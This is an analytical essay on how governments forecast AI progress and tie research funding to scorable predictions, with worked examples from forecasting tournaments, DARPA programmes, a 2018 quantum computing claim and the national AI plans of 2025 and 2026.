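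Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. They underestimated software that was improving quickly and overestimated equipment that companies still had to build and sell. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, but quantum computers and brain-inspired chips are much more like carbon-capture machines than like language models.

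Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the formula. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit a formula. Still, the result suggests that a ministry could improve its forecasts at little cost by extending the trend first and then asking forecasters what might break it. The second step would have helped Brockman's forecast of compute, since money was the obvious constraint.

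Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people predicted how AI would perform by the end of 2025. They expected the best model to solve 40 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and it solved 40.7 per cent. They overestimated the top score on one programming test and underestimated it on a hacking test, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model scored 82.

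The forecasters' largest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The underestimate is surprising because most of the forecasters worked in AI or had studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. It matters for predicting enabling technologies because revenue helps pay for compute, so forecasters who underestimate revenue by half will probably underestimate compute too.

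The council had also suggested repeating expert surveys often enough to see opinions change, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now does this every month or so. Its experts, too, have had trouble keeping up. In the spring of 2026 the median expert predicted that the best result on METR's 80 per cent measure would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. In an earlier report on the panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are a handful of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that forecast implies a risk of about 6 per cent a year:

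1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 0.06

Officials can't learn much about a forecast like this from a single year's outcome, but if the panel gave a probability for each year on dozens of questions, they could check its judgement long before 2040.

Cost has been another obstacle. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters used to take weeks and thousands of dollars, but that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. This is consistent with the results of a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points a question. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this gap was well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. A research agency could now put hundreds of questions about its portfolio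 to AI systems and repeat them every month. It should choose the systems carefully, because a team of all 274 in the tournament did much worse than the best ten.

Forecasts help only if someone asks the right question. A forecasting tournament in 2016 would probably have included questions about image recognition and Go, but nobody could have asked about the transformer, which had not yet been invented. Officials can partly avoid this problem by asking what AI systems will be able to do rather than which techniques will be invented. For example, they could have asked, "How many of these 20 tasks will a single trained model perform by 2026?" This would have tested the assumption that each model performs only one task, and forecasters could have answered it without knowing how the model would work.

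Scenarios are the main alternative. Bengio and colleagues include four from the OECD for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and call all of them plausible. Sarma and colleagues favour this approach because defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing how likely it is. That is sensible for emergencies but less useful for dividing a research budget, because a government that considers every outcome plausible can't find out later whether its expectations were accurate.

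### Attaching conditions to research money

Forecasts are of little use unless they affect spending. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected them partly because they seldom show what difference a decision would make. A minister who knows that a technology has a 20 per cent chance of success still doesn't know whether another $100 million would raise that chance. Forecasters should therefore give two probabilities, one with the extra funding and one without.

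An agency could also label each line of its budget as a forecast or a hedge. For a forecast, it would give a date and the probability that the technology will improve AI by then. For a hedge, it would give the small chance of success and the size of the benefit that would justify the spending. This would make it harder for a long shot to turn gradually into a promise, as happened with brain-like computing in the Human Brain Project. The people who know the technology best also want the money and will tend to exaggerate the benefit, so somebody else should set the numbers. Sarma and colleagues likewise want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

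Governments can reduce the risk of backing the wrong design by paying for performance. Japan did the opposite in 1982, when its industry ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers for AI. The engineers built special parallel machines for logic programming, in which software draws conclusions from written rules, but ordinary computers improved faster and logic programming did not become the main method of AI. DARPA's driverless vehicle race offered a prize to any team whose vehicle could finish a desert course, whatever sensors or software it used. No vehicle got further than about 7 miles in 2004, but five finished a similar course the next year.

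Performance targets have a drawback too, because competitors build for the target. A government that sets a narrow test may get a machine that passes it and does little else. Driving a desert course without traffic, for example, turned out to be much easier than driving in a city.

Agencies can save a lot of money by setting a review date and a condition for stopping a project. The long shot in the earlier example costs 1 unit and has a 5 per cent chance of returning 50, for an expected profit of 1.5. Suppose the agency spends only 0.2 before a review, and that every project that would eventually succeed passes, along with a quarter of those that would fail.

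chance of passing = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.29

expected cost = 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43

The expected profit rises to about 2.1. But if the review also stops half of the eventual successes, the expected return falls to 1.25 and the profit to about 0.8, which is worse than having no review.

Neural networks are the best example of why a bad review shouldn't end a field's funding, since they would have failed almost any test of practical value for long stretches between the 1970s and the 2000s. Canada benefited because CIFAR began funding a group led by Geoffrey Hinton in 2004, when most researchers preferred other methods. A sensible rule would let reviewers cut a doubtful field back to a few small, long-term grants but not close it.

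DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in 2024, combines several of these ideas. It aims to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs, and it accepts any type of qubit. A company can receive up to $1 million to describe its design, up to $15 million to produce a detailed plan and up to $300 million for tests of its hardware, so most of the money is awarded only after DARPA has seen evidence from the earlier stages. Close to 20 companies entered the first stage, and by November 2025 DARPA had moved 11 of them to the second. The programme is too new to show whether it can identify the companies that will succeed.

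Reviews should sometimes lead to more spending. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should make governments reconsider their assumptions, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, or AI carrying out more than half of AI research. A comparable trigger set in 2016 might have been a single network matching specialised systems at several unrelated language tasks. GPT-2 came close enough to this in February 2019 to justify a review, four months before the American government reissued its plan.

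### A 2018 claim about quantum computing, rewritten

Lamar Smith told a House hearing in June 2018 that putting quantum research to practical use "will create scientific and technological discoveries, especially in the field of artificial intelligence". He gave no date, probability or definition of a discovery, so nobody can prove the prediction wrong. The version below uses only information available at the time. Its probabilities are illustrative, but a cautious expert might have given similar ones.

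| Element | Smith's claim | Scorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Quantum research creates discoveries in AI | A quantum processor cuts the cost of training or running a leading AI system by at least 10 per cent, including the cost of loading the data |
| Leading system | Not defined | One with the best published score on any of five tests named in advance |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2023, and again 31 December 2028 |
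| Probability | "Will" | 1 per cent by the first date, 5 per cent by the second |
| Evidence | None named | The developer's technical report, checked by the standards agency NIST; if there is no report, the answer is no |

The dates roughly match the five years of funding that Congress later authorised and the end of the ten-year plan it asked for. The 10 per cent threshold excludes token uses, such as a company training a model partly on quantum-generated data so that it can announce a first. A missing report counts as a no, even though companies can be secretive, because a firm selling quantum computers would be very keen to publicise such a success.

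The first deadline has passed, and the predicted result did not happen. A forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, while Smith's claim scores about 0.90 if "will" meant 95 per cent. The second deadline is still open. Within weeks, Ewin Tang showed that a conventional computer could match one of the most promising quantum learning algorithms, which would have given a forecaster reason to lower the 5 per cent estimate.

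Tang's result is also hard to classify under the new wording. It was a machine learning discovery that came from quantum research, so Smith could argue that it proved the point. The scorable version excludes it because no quantum processor was involved. Disputes like this are a good reason for a forecaster and a critic to agree on the wording beforehand, and perhaps to ask a second question about theory.

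Congress was deciding whether to spend money, so it also needed to know the probability without the new law. Suppose that experts had said 5 per cent with the act and 4 per cent without it. If AI had been the only reason to spend $1.2 billion, a breakthrough would have had to be worth at least

$1.2 billion ÷ 0.01 = $120 billion

A supporter could have defended that figure, but the calculation would have shown members how much the case for the act depended on codebreaking, sensors and chemistry.

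A forecast with a deadline also needs a starting date. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that the current trend would multiply it by about 3,000. If compute grows fivefold each year, it reaches the first figure in three years and the second in five, so a reader who doesn't know the starting date could be wrong by a factor of 25.

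### The strategies of 2025 and 2026

Governments have since published new plans that give computing power much more prominence. Most of their deadlines have not arrived, so it is too early to score the plans' accuracy, but the scoring rubric can already be used to check whether they contain statements that can be scored later.

| Plan | Main technical bet | Figures and dates | Compared with 2016–2019 |
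|---|---|---|---|
| America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Data centres, chips and electricity | Over 90 actions, few with numbers | Compute has moved near the top; still no probabilities |
| Genesis Mission (US, November 2025) | A shared computing platform for AI in science | First demonstration due within 270 days | Short deadlines that outsiders can check |
| Compute Roadmap (UK, July 2025) | Public computing for researchers | 20 times the 2025 capacity by 2030 | A clear target where there was none |
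| AI Continent Action Plan (EU, April 2025) | Up to five very large computing sites | About 100,000 advanced chips each | Ambitious, but counts chips, which will date |
| AI Plus (China, August 2025) | Wide use of AI across the economy | Over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, 90 per cent by 2030 | Dated, but about use and not about causes of progress |
| Party recommendations for China's 2026–2030 plan (October 2025) | Computing power, algorithms and data | 2030 | Repeats the unranked list |

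The new plans mostly avoid the quantum mistake. The order that created the Genesis Mission lists quantum information science as a field in which AI should speed up research, which reverses Smith's claim and fits the evidence better. China's recommendations list quantum technology among the industries of the future, separately from AI. The American action plan also calls for research into entirely new approaches to AI, on the grounds that language models may not be the last big change. This is a good hedge, though the plan does not specify what share of the budget it should get.

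The British target looks enormous until one compares it with the growth of the field. Twenty times as much capacity in five years is

20^(1/5) ≈ 1.82, or 82 per cent a year

while the compute in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that provides most of the current capacity, has 5,448 chips. Twenty machines of that size would have about 109,000, or 7 per cent of the capacity that Colossus 2 in Memphis already has. Even if the plan succeeds completely, British academics will fall further behind the leading companies, unless those companies slow down. The roadmap makes more sense as a way to let researchers test ideas and examine models than as an attempt to build the best ones.

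The five European sites are meant for training very large models and would have about 500,000 chips in total. If each chip did the work of two or three H100s, together they would have roughly the capacity that Colossus 2 has today. The European Commission's earlier plan for exascale computers finished about two years late, and a similar delay would be more damaging here because the frontier moves faster. A better target would specify the result, such as enough computing power to train a model equal to the world's best of 18 months before, and use that to determine the number of chips.

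Some critics think governments now focus too much on hardware. In *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, Kerry and Mishra (2026) argue that many countries are copying the same "AI stack" of computing power, chips, large models and general rules. They recommend that each country choose two or three industries in which it is already strong and build up the data and skills to use AI there. Their figures support part of this argument. About 42 per cent of private investment between 2014 and 2025 went to a category covering AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so a small state that builds its own version will add very little to what companies already supply.

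Their advice on getting economic value from AI is reasonable, because a port or a hospital needs its own data and trained staff whichever model it uses. But if governments use it as a guide to what will make AI better, they risk repeating France's 2018 mistake of planning for a separate kind of AI in each of four chosen sectors.

The plans are right to rank compute highly. It has been the main driver of progress for a decade, and it will remain useful if the best methods change, since post-training and AI agents also need a great deal of it. But some governments wrongly conclude that because compute drives AI, the state must own the machines. India and Brazil can use models trained in Texas, and a university can rent chips. Public ownership needs a further justification, such as security, research access or fear of dependence on foreign companies. A strategy should state that justification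 openly, because different aims call for different machines.

This time, governments are more likely to overlook the use of AI to improve AI. Their plans cover the use of AI in science at much greater length, although Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18 per cent when asked to suppose that AI systems could outperform people on month-long research projects.
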